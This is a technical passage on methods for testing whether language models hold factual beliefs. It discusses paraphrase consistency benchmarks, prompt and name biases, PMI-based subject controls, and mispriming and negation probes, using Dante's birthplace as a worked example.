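Many of ParaRel's templates are nearly the same sentence. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, give the example of "[X] works as [Y]" and "[X], who works as [Y]". Their collection, MyriadLAMA, has 100 templates for each of LAMA's 41 relations. They wrote five for each relation, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and removed poor ones by hand. Combining the templates with alternative names for the subjects gives 6.5 million sentences. A set of tests called BELIEF uses these sentences to measure accuracy,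 consistency and overconfidence.

On BELIEF, three versions of BERT had consistency scores between 15% and 17%. That is far below the 61% on ParaRel, but BELIEF lets the model answer with any word in its vocabulary instead of choosing from a candidate set, so two answers have many more ways to differ.

For autoregressive models, Zhao and colleagues wrote an instruction to fill the blank with one word. With the instruction alone, Llama2-7B was 12.7% consistent. With four solved examples in the same template, it reached 41.6%. Some of that gain is a matter of format, because the share of one-word answers rose from 48% to 93% at the same time. These are the results for several models with four such examples and only the five handwritten templates:

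| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 67.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama2-70B | 77.8% | 44.5% |
| Llama2-70B, trained to follow instructions | 72.3% | 42.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 73.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama3-70B | 82.1% | 46.4% |

The low agreement scores exaggerate how unsettled these models are, because the test can count two right answers as a disagreement. MyriadLAMA accepts several correct objects, and several names for each. "Guitar" and "piano" are both right for an instrument that John Lennon played, but they don't match. Llama3-70B gets a right answer 82.1% of the time on average, so both sentences in a pair must get right answers at least 64.2% of the time (2 × 82.1 − 100). But only 46.4% of pairs agreed, so in at least 17.8% of pairs the test counted two right answers as a disagreement. The size of the exaggeration is hard to tell from the averages.

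### Recent tests with instructions and answer options

The newest large test is multiple-choice. In *PROOF*, Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026) turned facts from a July 2026 copy of Wikidata into 18,486 questions, such as where Solomon Mikhoels was assassinated (Minsk). They tested 18 open-weight models, each with a fixed set-up. The options always include "I don't know" and "No correct option" alongside the possible answers. Each question has nine wordings. Seven are neutral, such as a concise, a conversational and an official one. The other two push a wrong option, either with a false hint or by mentioning an alleged expert who insists on it.

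PROOF reports changes in accuracy rather than agreement between pairs of wordings, but a change in accuracy limits how high agreement can be. Under the concise formulation, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's accuracy fell by 26.5 points, from 36.9% to about 10.4%. The questions and options were the same, so the model must have changed its answer to at least 26.5% of the questions and kept it on at most 73.5%. The same formulation raised Granite-3.3-8b-instruct's accuracy by 14.8 points. A small change in accuracy doesn't prove that a model's answers stayed the same, because the model can lose some right answers while gaining others.

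Under the worse of the two hostile formulations for each model, models abandoned between 9% and 79% of their correct answers, depending on the model. Few of those changes were to the false answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct abandoned 72% of its correct answers when the question mentioned the expert, but it switched to the expert's option in under 1% of the cases where it could have. Models often chose "I don't know", "No correct option" or some other wrong answer instead. These formulations test how a model responds to pressure, so a tester shouldn't count them as paraphrases.

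Unlike ParaRel, PROOF changes the instructions around the question and leaves the sentence about the fact alone, so it can't show whether "born in" and "birthplace" get different answers about Dante. Also unlike ParaRel, but like BEAR, it has the model choose the answer from a list instead of producing it. A list brings in habits unrelated to the fact, such as a preference for a particular letter. If the options stay in the same order, that preference will look like consistency. Chetvergov and colleagues say their results don't show what a model believes.

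Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, show how strong the effect of position can be. They moved the same four options through all four positions. One version of DeepSeek-R1 chose the correct option in 2 of 18 cases when it came first and in 13 of 18 when it came last. (These were questions on which the model had just given in to a user's false correction, so its answers were probably less stable than usual.)

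Their main study uses open questions. They asked eight models 1,500 factual questions, each in two independent wordings, and for each model kept the questions it got right both times. The share kept ranged from 1.5% for the smallest DeepSeek model to 20.9% for Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B. This measures accuracy under two wordings, so a low share may mean that the model didn't know the answers in either wording.

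A smaller check by Dutta and colleagues is more useful for judging the effect of rewording. They took 115 cases in which a model had answered correctly and asked again. With the original wording, 108 answers were correct, and with new wording, 101 were. About half of the failures with new wording would therefore have been expected without any rewording. The cases were a selected group, and the researchers don't treat the difference as confirmed, but the comparison is worth copying. A tester who samples replies should give the model the same sentence several times to see how much its answers vary without rewording.

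Each wording should also go in a separate conversation. In 46 cases where Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B had accepted a false correction, it answered only 16 correctly when the full conversation remained in its context. It answered 42 correctly when a neutral reply replaced the pressure to accept the correction.

Consistency also gives some indication of whether recent models are right. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared several measures on 16 models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a correct answer had a higher paraphrase consistency than a wrong one 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Repeating the identical question did slightly better, at 79%, and it beat paraphrasing on all six of the paper's tests. The best measure, at 82%, kept the question and put an irrelevant sentence in front, such as "An artist might release an EP during any year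 of their career." Such a sentence is easy to add to a set of paraphrases, since it can't alter the meaning of the question.

### When the sentences cause the disagreement

A change of answer counts against the model having a belief only if the two sentences mean the same thing, and often they don't. BERT's answers about Adriaan Pauw are wrong on any reading, but "is native to" more naturally takes a country or a region than a city, so even a well-informed model might change its answer there. Zhao and colleagues found a worse case in LPAQA, where the mined template "[X] to meet [Y]" was supposed to express a person's place of work. A simple check is to look for a person for whom one sentence would be true and the other false. If one exists, the sentences aren't paraphrases for this purpose.

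Automatic checks miss many of these faults. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, one program wrote the paraphrases and another verified them. Two of the researchers then reviewed 690 questions by hand, and 457 passed. Some of the others failed because of the recorded answer or the false alternatives rather than the paraphrase.

Grammar and punctuation can change a model's answer even when the meaning is clear. Hagström and colleagues mention "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", where "in" would be normal, and "Solar Mass is named after Sun", which lacks "the". Such errors affected the consistency of every model they tested. In Fierro and Søgaard's test, removing the final full stop lowered the English BERT's consistency from 57% to 53% and its accuracy from 39% to 32%. All the templates in a set should therefore end the same way.

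Answers can also differ in detail without conflicting. The candidate set for birthplaces in ParaRel contains both Glasgow and Scotland, and a model that gives each of them once hasn't contradicted itself. Elazar and colleagues' definition treats two different cities as a contradiction, but not a city and its country. Their score, however, counts two answers as consistent only if they are the same word. If the invented model answers Florence three times, Italy once and Tuscany once, its consistency is 0.3. That is lower than when it was split between Florence and Rome, even though all five answers can be true together.

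The tester can deal with this by restricting the candidate set to cities. For open questions, it is better to classify each pair of answers as the same, compatible or conflicting, and report the share of each. Only conflicting pairs are evidence against the model having a settled view.

Agreement across wordings comes too easily when the subject's name reveals the answer. ParaRel, unlike BEAR, includes such subjects. For the Nokia N9, for example, a model can copy "Nokia" in every wording.

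### Overlap between whole lists

Agreement on the first answer ignores the rest of the ranked list. Top-k overlap compares the lists instead. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of the $k$ most probable answers to two sentences, then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k}$$

Two wordings can have different first answers but a high top-4 overlap, or the same first answer but a low overlap. Suppose the model's top four answers to one sentence about Dante are Rome, Florence, Venice and Siena, in that order, and its top four for another wording are Florence, Rome, Siena and Venice. The first answers differ, but the overlap is 100%. If the lists were instead Florence, Rome, Venice and Siena for one wording and Florence, Pisa, Lucca and Naples for the other, the first answers would match, but the overlap would be 25%.

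Atlas often gave the same answer to two wordings of a question even when it retrieved different evidence for each. Its sets of 20 retrieved passages overlapped by 51% on average, while its answers agreed 74% of the time.

For a relation with only one correct answer, the model's first answer matters most. If its top answers overlap heavily across rewordings but the first one changes, this suggests that the model favours a few answers without consistently ranking one first. For a relation with several correct answers, overlap is the better measure. For example, BERT-large named Greece in one sentence about Albania's neighbours and Kosovo in another, and both answers were right. ParaRel therefore leaves such relations out of its consistency score and reports their agreement separately, at 52.9% for BERT-large.

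The overlap between two sets of answers needs a baseline. Any two sets of four cities from a list of five share at least three, so an overlap of 75% there is uninformative. With a longer list, the tester can compare the overlap for two sentences about Dante with the overlap for one sentence about Dante and one about somebody else. If the second overlap is nearly as high, the answers mostly reflect which cities the model assigns high probability to as birthplaces in general.

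### Combining the answers

Once the tester has several ranked lists, there are different ways to get one result from them. This table shows how the invented model might divide its probability among three cities in the five sentences:

| Sentence | Florence | Rome | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dante was born in [MASK]. | 0.39 | **0.48** | 0.13 |
| Dante was born in the city of [MASK]. | **0.45** | 0.40 | 0.15 |
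| Dante's birthplace is [MASK]. | **0.44** | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| The city where Dante was born is [MASK]. | **0.46** | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Dante came into the world in [MASK]. | 0.15 | **0.75** | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.378 | **0.492** | 0.130 |

A majority vote gives Florence, by three to two, but averaging the probabilities gives Rome, by 11 points. The vote counts a lead of 3 points the same as a lead of 60, so it doesn't reflect that Florence's wins were all narrow. The average takes the margins into account, but a single sentence can decide it. Without the last sentence, Florence would be ahead by 0.435 to 0.428, which is practically a tie.

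Averaging reduces the effect of a biased template if there are enough others. Zhao and colleagues replaced the subject with meaningless text to see which answers their templates for "instance of" made likely on their own. One template, "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements", gave "science" a probability of 53%, compared with an average of 8% over all the templates. That template adds about half a percentage point to the average for "science" when there are 100 templates, but would add more than ten points if there were only five.

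A worst-case rule accepts an answer only if it is the model's top answer for every sentence. Elazar and colleagues' strictest score works this way but also requires the answer to be correct, a condition that a tester studying beliefs should drop. In this example, the rule accepts neither city. Passing is strong evidence for an answer, but it becomes harder with each added sentence. If each sentence has a 90% chance of producing Florence, independently of the others, all five will do so 59% of the time, and all of 20 only 12% of the time. One bad template is also enough to make the rule reject a firmly held answer.

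The opposite rule, which accepts an answer if any sentence produces it, is far too lenient. Zhao and colleagues used it to estimate the most a model might have stored. The version of BERT that masks whole words averaged 13.6% accuracy over all the templates, but for 66.4% of the facts, at least one wording produced the right answer. With 100 templates and several names for a subject, a model has many chances to produce the right word by luck. If each of 100 sentences had an independent 5% chance of producing Florence, at least one almost certainly would.

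It makes sense to report both the vote and the average, and to look at each sentence when the two disagree. In the table, the last sentence gives a different result from the others. "Came into the world" is an unusual phrase, so before dropping that sentence, the tester should check whether the phrase also favours Rome in sentences about other people.

### How many wordings are enough

Five sentences are a small sample of the ways to ask where Dante was born. If they were independent draws from all the suitable wordings, the standard-error formula for repeated replies would apply to them too, and would give 0.22 for Florence's share of three in five. That formula is unreliable for such small samples, so the table uses Wilson intervals, which behave better:

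| Sentences that give Florence | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |

If three out of five wordings give Florence, the true share across all wordings could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly nine-tenths. If the true share is about 60%, it takes around 100 sentences to show that Florence has a majority, but about 20 are enough to distinguish a share of 90% from an even split. The ten pairs used for the consistency score don't reduce this uncertainty, because they come from the same five answers.

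These intervals are too narrow if the sentences resemble one another, as they usually do. In ParaRel, BERT-large was 78.7% consistent on pairs of sentences that shared both their main words and their grammatical structure, and 61.1% consistent over all pairs, although the two figures come from different sets of templates. BERT-large also makes the same mistakes on similar sentences. When asked for the maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss, it correctly answered "Nissan" after "is produced by", but "Renault" for both "is created by" and "[X], created by". Because those last two wordings are so similar, the two "Renault" answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

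Suppose that the sentences fall into families of $m$ close variants, and that $\rho$ is the correlation between the answers of two sentences in the same family. Then $n$ sentences are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. MyriadLAMA's 100 templates for a relation come from five handwritten sentences, so they form families of 20. If the correlation were 0.5 (an assumed value), they would be worth about 100/10.5, or 9.5 independent sentences. Twenty sentences with nothing in common beyond their meaning would be worth more than twice as much.

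New constructions are therefore a better use of effort than small edits. For the Dante statement, a tester can vary the verb, use the noun "birthplace", begin with the city and ask an open question, and have more than one person write the sentences. Dutta and colleagues used more than one writer in an experiment on how the wording of a false correction affects a model. Two of them each wrote six versions without seeing any replies, and the statistical analysis used a sample size of 12, one for each version, however many questions each version covered. Similarly, 1,000 sampled replies to five sentences measure the response to those sentences very precisely, but still test only five wordings.

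## Separating a belief about the subject from a guess

A model can give a stable answer without any information about the subject. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) tested the autoregressive model GPT-2 XL on people who don't exist, including one named Serok Nuvrome. In six wordings of a sentence about his citizenship, "Ukraine" was among the model's three most probable answers. The training texts can't have covered Nuvrome's citizenship, so the answer must have come from something else, most likely the sound of his name.

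A model may guess the object from a name that suggests a nationality, or from a template that favours the same object whatever the subject is. The subject's name may also contain the answer, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by [MASK]." These shortcuts often lead to the recorded object, and can do so however the sentence is worded, so measuring accuracy and consistency doesn't reveal them.

### Answers that come from the template

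Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested how far BERT-large's answers depend on the facts in question. They built WIKI-UNI, a set of 70,000 facts with the same 41 relations as LAMA's T-REx facts. Within each relation, every object occurs equally often. If BERT relied mainly on the subjects, its answers should have been much more varied on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA, but they hardly changed:

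| Average over relations | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of facts covered by the five most common recorded objects | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Share of facts covered by BERT's five most common answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| P@1 | 30.4% | 16.5% |

They then hid the subject as well, with sentences such as "[MASK] was born in [MASK].", and read the probabilities at the second blank. In more than half of the relations, these probabilities correlated above 0.6 with the distribution of BERT's answers for real subjects. This is prompt bias, where the wording makes some answers likely before the model has any information about the subject. Saynova and colleagues found it in GPT-2 XL too, which always completed "[X] is affiliated with the religion of" with "Islam".

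Prompt bias can raise a score if the template favours the test's most common answers. For place of work, LAMA's "[X] used to work in [MASK]" scored 11.0%, while the mined template "[X] was born in [MASK]" scored 40.3%, even though it is about place of birth. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) corrected answers for what the model predicts from the template alone, and the most successful templates then scored close to the handwritten ones. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) found the same bias in templates learned from training facts.

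Cao and colleagues also checked whether example sentences do more than show the type of answer expected. Ten examples raised P@1 from 30.4% to 36.2%, but among answers of the right type, the recorded object moved up the ranking for 33% of the facts and down for 31%. The examples therefore hardly helped BERT choose between answers of the same type, such as two cities.

Cao and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that BERT's answers are mostly "guided guessing". BERT was right 16.5% of the time on WIKI-UNI, where always giving the most common object would be right only 1.7% of the time, so the subject clearly affects its answers. Obscure subjects may also explain some of the drop in accuracy from LAMA to WIKI-UNI, because WIKI-UNI samples its facts at random from Wikidata, whereas LAMA's subjects all have Wikipedia pages. A correlation between whole distributions also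 can't show whether a particular answer, such as Florence for Dante, comes from the template.

### Answers that come from the name

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, describe a quiz contestant who correctly says that the actor Jean Marais's native language is French. The contestant then answers Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, which casts doubt on whether they knew the first answer. BERT-base gave the same two answers. It also answered Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, both French-speaking.

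To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues removed facts with helpful names from LAMA and called the result LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". They used two filters:

- The string-match filter deletes a fact if the subject's name contains the object, as with "Apple Watch" and "Apple". It removed 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers.
- The person-name filter has BERT complete "[X] is a common name in the following language: [MASK]." for each part of a person's name, with "city" or "country" in place of "language" where the relation requires it. If the recorded object is among the top three answers for either part, the filter deletes the fact.

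These are BERT-base's P@1 scores, in percent:

| Facts | All of LAMA | After the string-match filter | After both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relations | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Named after | 61.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Manufacturer | 85.6 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Native language | 72.2 | 72.1 | 45.8 |
| Place of birth (T-REx) | 21.1 | 20.6 | 9.8 |

The row for place of birth is the most relevant to Dante. The filters deleted 216 of the 944 facts, and the scores imply that BERT got about 59% of those right, compared with 9.8% of the 728 that remained.

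The deleted facts are unlikely to have been simply easier. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that receives a vector learned from Wikipedia in place of the subject's name. Deleting those facts barely lowered its score, from 29.1% to 28.2%, so the remaining facts were harder mainly for a model that had to work from names.

LAMA-UHN probably underestimates how many birthplaces BERT has stored. Its name filter deletes a fact whenever the name alone is enough to guess the answer, even if BERT also learned the fact. In the facts that remain, the name tends to suggest a wrong answer, which can outrank a correct one that BERT has stored less firmly. LAMA-UHN's filters also don't remove prompt bias.

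A more recent test, in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, pairs the same facts with two sets of wrong options. The model chooses between the correct object and four false ones. In the easy version, the false objects are random picks from the same relation. In the hard version, they resemble the correct one; for birthplaces, they include cities from the region the person's name suggests. A model with 572 million parameters, trained on English, got 68.8% right with the easy options and 55.2% with the hard ones.

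Some of that gap may reflect real but vague information. A model that has learned only that Dante was Tuscan can rule out Tokyo but can't choose between Florence and Siena. The candidate set for the Dante statement should include Siena, Pisa and Bologna, because an Italian-sounding name makes all of them more likely.

### Sorting answers into recall, heuristics and guesswork

Saynova and colleagues combine several of these checks in a method called PRISM, which they use to collect clear examples of different kinds of answer. Exact fact recall means that the model has memorised the fact and retrieves it. Heuristics recall means that it relies on a shortcut, such as a name or the template. Guesswork means that it gives an answer of the right type without confidence. (A fourth category covers ordinary text that doesn't state a fact.)

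An answer counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases, and as guesswork if it appears for only one. For example, GPT-2 XL gave "Russia" for only one wording of a sentence about the origin of Sonar Kollektiv, which is from Berlin. Three checks are used to detect shortcuts: whether the subject's name contains the answer, whether the model associates the name with the city or country given as the answer, and whether the answer still ranks in the top ten when "He" or "She" replaces the subject. Wikipedia page views are used to estimate whether the model is likely to have memorised anything about the subject.

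They applied these checks to 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier researchers had used to study how models recall facts. A shortcut could explain the answer for 510 of them, and others had subjects too obscure for the model to have likely memorised the fact. The remaining 478 or so, about 40%, looked like recall.

Saynova and colleagues traced answers inside the models with much the same method that Guo and colleagues used on LLaDA. The middle layers at the end of the subject's name mattered most for recalled facts, while no single position stood out for heuristics. A small classifier trained on these measurements identified the category correctly 72 to 78% of the time, depending on the model, where chance would give 25%. This is good evidence that the categories differ, but the classifier makes too many errors to reliably categorize a single answer.

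The checks also miss some shortcuts, as Saynova and colleagues acknowledge. Their examples of exact recall include "Singapore" for the citizenship of Thomas Ong and "Japan" for the origin of Shibuya-kei, a style of pop music. But a model could guess both answers from the names, since Ong is a common surname in Singapore and Shibuya is a district of Tokyo. The checks can also mistake recall for a guess, because a model doesn't necessarily use a shortcut that is available. For example, it may have learned where Dante was born even though it could guess Italy from his name.

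### The subject-free control

The most direct check for a single statement is the subject-free control, which means removing the subject and seeing how the probabilities change. Cao and colleagues replace the subject with a second blank, which works only for masked models. A pronoun, as in "He was born in [MASK].", works for both masked and left-to-right models. The rest of the sentence and the candidate set have to stay the same.

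Suppose the invented model gives Rome 0.05 and Florence 0.01 when the subject is missing. With Dante in the sentence, it gave Rome 0.22 and Florence 0.18. Naming Dante therefore multiplies Rome's probability by 4.4 and Florence's by 18, which reverses the ranking. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, between the subject and the answer:

$$\text{PMI}(s, o \mid r) = \log_2 \frac{p(o \mid s, r)}{p(o \mid r)}$$

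Here $p(o \mid s, r)$ is the probability of object $o$ in the full sentence, and $p(o \mid r)$ is its probability with the subject $s$ removed, leaving only the wording for relation $r$. PMI is zero if naming the subject doesn't change the object's probability. It is 2.1 for Rome and 4.2 for Florence.

PMI is unreliable for rare answers, because a small increase in a tiny probability can produce a large ratio. If naming Dante raised the probability of Fiesole, a small town, from 0.00001 to 0.0005, the ratio would be 50 and Fiesole would rank above Florence, although the model would almost never give it as an answer. If the probabilities are estimated from sampled replies, such an answer may also never appear when the subject is absent, which leaves the ratio undefined.

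Common answers have the opposite problem. No probability can exceed 1, so Rome's ratio can't exceed 20, while Florence's can reach 100. If the model gave Rome 0.70 and Florence 0.18, the ratios would be 14 and 18. PMI would rank Florence higher, although the model gives Rome about four times the probability. It is safer to compute PMI only for answers that already have a reasonable probability, and to use it to check whether the subject affects an answer's probability, not to choose the answer.

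The reversal in the Dante example therefore doesn't show that the model believes the answer is Florence. A person might start out thinking Rome is five times as likely as Florence because it is larger. If she then gets evidence about Dante that favours Florence by about four to one, she should still consider Rome slightly more likely. The model's probabilities of 0.22 for Rome and 0.18 for Florence fit the same pattern. The ratio reverses the ranking because it measures the evidence about Dante without the starting preference, which the original ranking includes.

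Whether the tester should correct for that starting preference depends on where it comes from. If it reflects how many people are born in each city, it is a reasonable part of the model's view. If it comes from the phrase "born in", it should change when the phrase changes. The tester should therefore run the control on every wording, including "came into the world", which gave Rome 0.75.

The control also can't tell whether the model is responding to Dante or just to an Italian name. To find out, the tester can run the same sentence with invented Italian names. All these figures are invented:

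| Subject | Rome | Florence |
|---|---|---|
| He | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Average of 20 invented Italian names | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Dante | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Using an Italian name multiplies the probability of Rome by 4 and of Florence by 6. Using Dante's name instead of another Italian name multiplies Rome's probability by a further 1.1 and Florence's by a further 3. Nearly all of Rome's increase therefore comes from the name being Italian, while at least half of Florence's probability seems to depend on the name being Dante's.

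Even then, the model may associate "Florence" with Dante whether or not the sentence is about his birth. *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (2023) addresses this with a second ratio, which compares the full sentence with one that keeps the subject but leaves out the relation. Its final score is the geometric mean of the two ratios. Looking at them separately is also useful, because a large value for one can hide a small value for the other. If Florence is just as probable in "Dante visited [MASK]." as in "Dante was born in [MASK].", the model may have linked Dante to the city without having a belief about his birthplace.

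### When an inference from a name is a belief

One objection to excluding answers that come from a name is that people often form beliefs this way. Someone who hears of a man named Hirashima Hideyoshi will probably believe that he is Japanese, and may be right to. GPT-2 XL also gave "Japan" as the citizenship of this invented person. Such inferences can draw on real facts. For example, *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) has a language model recall real people who share a name and predicts a nationality from them.

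Even an answer that comes entirely from the template can be a belief. In "Dante was born on the planet [MASK].", naming Dante would hardly change the probability of "Earth", so its PMI would be close to zero. But it would be strange to deny that a model believes Dante was born on Earth just because it would believe the same of anybody.

The objection holds for belief but not for knowledge. Saynova and colleagues want to exclude guesswork because most scholars agree that a lucky guess isn't knowledge. The minimal definition of belief from Fierro and colleagues doesn't mention where a model's confidence comes from, so the source of an answer doesn't determine whether the model believes it. That depends on whether the answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded or repeated, and whether the model relies on it when answering related questions.

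If BERT gave "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi in every wording and also treated him as a native Italian speaker elsewhere, it would have a false belief inferred from his name. GPT-2 XL answered "Russia" for Sonar Kollektiv in only one wording, so that answer is just a guess. The tester should record the source of a belief next to the verdict, because the source affects which other answers to expect from the model. For example, a belief inferred from a name will probably extend to other people with similar names.

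A belief's source also limits how specific it can reasonably be. The name "Dante" is a good reason to think somebody was born in Italy, but it gives little reason to prefer Florence to Siena. To check whether a model is relying on the name, a tester can leave it out, as in "The author of the Divine Comedy was born in the city of [MASK]." If the model still ranks Florence above the other Tuscan cities, the sound of Dante's name can't be the reason. The tester still won't know what the model learned in training, so some researchers add facts to the training data themselves.

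## Why a missing answer does not show disbelief

When "Florence" leads the list for several wordings and its lead depends on Dante's name, the tester has some evidence that the model believes Dante was born there. But "Florence" can rank far down the list even if the model doesn't believe he was born somewhere else. The model may have no information about Dante, it may rank "Firenze" or another correct answer higher, or the sentence may call for a different kind of word.

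Suppose that a tester could sort facts by what a model really thinks of them, and then counted how often the object reached the top three (invented figures):

| The model's view of the fact | Object in the top three | Object missing |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it | 60% | 40% |
| Has no information | 10% | 90% |
| Disbelieves it | 5% | 95% |

A top-three place is six times as likely if the model believes the fact as if it has no information. An object's absence from the top three is some evidence against belief, but it hardly helps to distinguish ignorance from disbelief, because it is almost as likely under ignorance (90%) as under disbelief (95%). In the test of multi-valued relations by Singhania and colleagues, BERT missed more than half of the correct objects or ranked them too low, but this doesn't mean it disbelieved all those facts.

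### From "Florence" to "not Rome"

A tester can sometimes infer disbelief in one answer from belief in another. Anyone who believes that Dante was born in Florence, and knows that people have only one birthplace, should reject Rome. The inference needs three things:

- The evidence for Florence must be strong in its own right.
- The relation must be single-valued.
- The two answers must exclude each other. Florence excludes Rome, but it doesn't exclude Tuscany or Firenze.

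If the probabilities were degrees of belief, the limit on Rome would be

$$p(\text{Rome}) \le 1 - p(\text{Florence})$$

If a model gave Florence a probability of 0.95, Rome could have at most 0.05. The invented model gave Florence only 0.18 and ranked Rome higher, so its list doesn't support the conclusion "not Rome". Even if Florence had a strong lead, "not Rome" would be the tester's inference, and the model might still accept Rome if asked about it separately.

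In a multi-valued relation, several answers can be true at once, but the probabilities of all possible answers must still add up to 1. BERT-large completed "Germany and [MASK] share a border." with Poland at 0.14, Austria at 0.12, France at 0.09 and Switzerland at 0.04. All four border Germany, but a higher probability for Poland leaves less for the others. Russia, which doesn't border Germany, also got 0.04, the same as Switzerland. To infer that BERT rejects Russia as a neighbour, a tester would need evidence that BERT has a full list of Germany's neighbours and treats it as complete.

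### How one word can displace a correct answer

A word elsewhere in the text can also make a model lose a correct answer. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, took LAMA facts that BERT-large had completed correctly and put a wrong word and a question mark before each sentence. They call this word a misprime, after psychology experiments in which one stimulus affects the response to the next. If the paper's logarithms are natural ones, BERT gave "fly" a probability of about 61% in "Birds can [MASK]." With "Talk?" in front, "fly" fell to about 8% and "talk" got about 82%.

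The table shows how many of the correct answers BERT lost. The last column covers the T-REx relations in which several subjects can share one object.

| Word in front of the sentence | Example for "Munich is located in [MASK]." | Birthplaces lost | T-REx facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random word | Dinosaurs? | 11.7% | 22.1% |
| The right answer for another subject | Somalia? | 44.7% | 48.3% |
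| A wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly | Prussia? | 99.5% | 59.9% |

Moving the highly ranked wrong answer further from the test sentence helped only a little. With 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know." between the two, BERT no longer gave the right answer for 98.4% of the birthplaces and 41.2% of the T-REx facts.

BERT's parameters were the same in every run, so it still had whatever it had stored about these people when the correct answers disappeared from its top predictions. The probability of "Moscow" as Anatoly Alexine's birthplace fell from about 30% to 0.2% when "Kiev?" came before the sentence. A tester who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that BERT rejected Moscow. Ordinary sentences can have the same effect. In "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of [MASK]", BERT chose "Antioch" over "Jerusalem". It is therefore best to keep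 the names of other possible answers out of the sentence and the text before it.

### Adding "not" to the sentence

A more direct test of disbelief is to negate the sentence and see what fills the blank. Kassner and Schütze added a negation to LAMA's templates and questions by hand, which gave them 42,867 negated sentences. These are some of BERT-large's leading answers:

| Original sentence | First answer | Negated sentence | First answer |
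|---|---|---|---|
| Birds can [MASK]. | fly (61%) | Birds cannot [MASK]. | fly (74%) |
| Marcel Oopa died in the city of [MASK]. | Paris (10%) | Marcel Oopa did not die in the city of [MASK]. | Paris (9%) |
| Platonism is named after [MASK]. | Plato (22%) | Platonism is not named after [MASK]. | Plato (79%) |
| Lexus is owned by [MASK]. | Toyota (25%) | Lexus is not owned by [MASK]. | Ferrari (37%) |

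Only the Lexus sentence got an answer that makes the negated sentence true. On T-REx, BERT-large gave the same first answer to a sentence and its negation for 45.0% of the facts in relations where several subjects share an object, and for 54.2% in relations that also allow several objects per subject. ELMo, an older kind of language model, did so for up to 89.4% of the facts in the first group.

When "not" was added to sentences about birthplaces, BERT-large's first answer stayed the same only 20.1% of the time, but its full ranking of answers changed little. The rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. Kassner and Schütze also compared pairs of sentences that had different subjects and no "not", such as one about Einstein's birthplace and one about Newton's. For most relations, changing the subject altered the ranking more than adding "not" did.

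A probability cut-off doesn't solve the problem. BERT gave "Paris" a probability of 10% where it was a correct answer and "Plato" 79% where it was a wrong one, so any cut-off low enough to accept "Paris" would also accept "Plato".

Even if a model handled "not" perfectly, its list of answers would be hard to interpret. "Dante was not born in [MASK]." is true for almost every city. People usually deny things that someone might otherwise believe, so a text is more likely to say that Dante was not born in Rome than that he was not born in Tokyo. A model trained to predict text should therefore rank Rome above Tokyo, even if it has stronger evidence against Tokyo. BERT completed "The capital of X is not" with words such as "listed", "known" and "mentioned". Kassner and Schütze count these answers as correct because such sentences are more common than ones that name a wrong capital.

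Suppose that the invented model's two leading answers to the negated Dante sentence are Rome at 0.20 and Florence at 0.15:

| Answer | Dante was born in [MASK]. | Dante was not born in [MASK]. |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Florence | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Florence is in the top three on both lists, so a top-3 rule implies that the model believes both that Dante was born in Florence and that he wasn't. The same is true of Rome. A top-1 rule avoids the contradiction about Florence but not the one about Rome, which comes first on both lists.

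The model probably does not hold these contradictory beliefs. More likely, "not" has little effect on its predictions, in which case the second list is no evidence that the model denies anything. The second list also casts some doubt on the first. If the same cities rank highest whether the sentence affirms or denies a birthplace, they may do so only because texts often mention them with Dante.

### Negation in newer models

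Newer models respond to negation, but often too weakly to change their answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight autoregressive models, including Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each prompt, they checked which of two answers scored higher. The models chose correctly on 92 to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. One of the failures was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

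Yet in over 95% of the pairs, adding the negation shifted the balance toward the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues traced some of the errors to attention in the later layers, which promoted words associated with the negated term. Blocking that attention raised accuracy on the negated prompts to between 64% and 69%.

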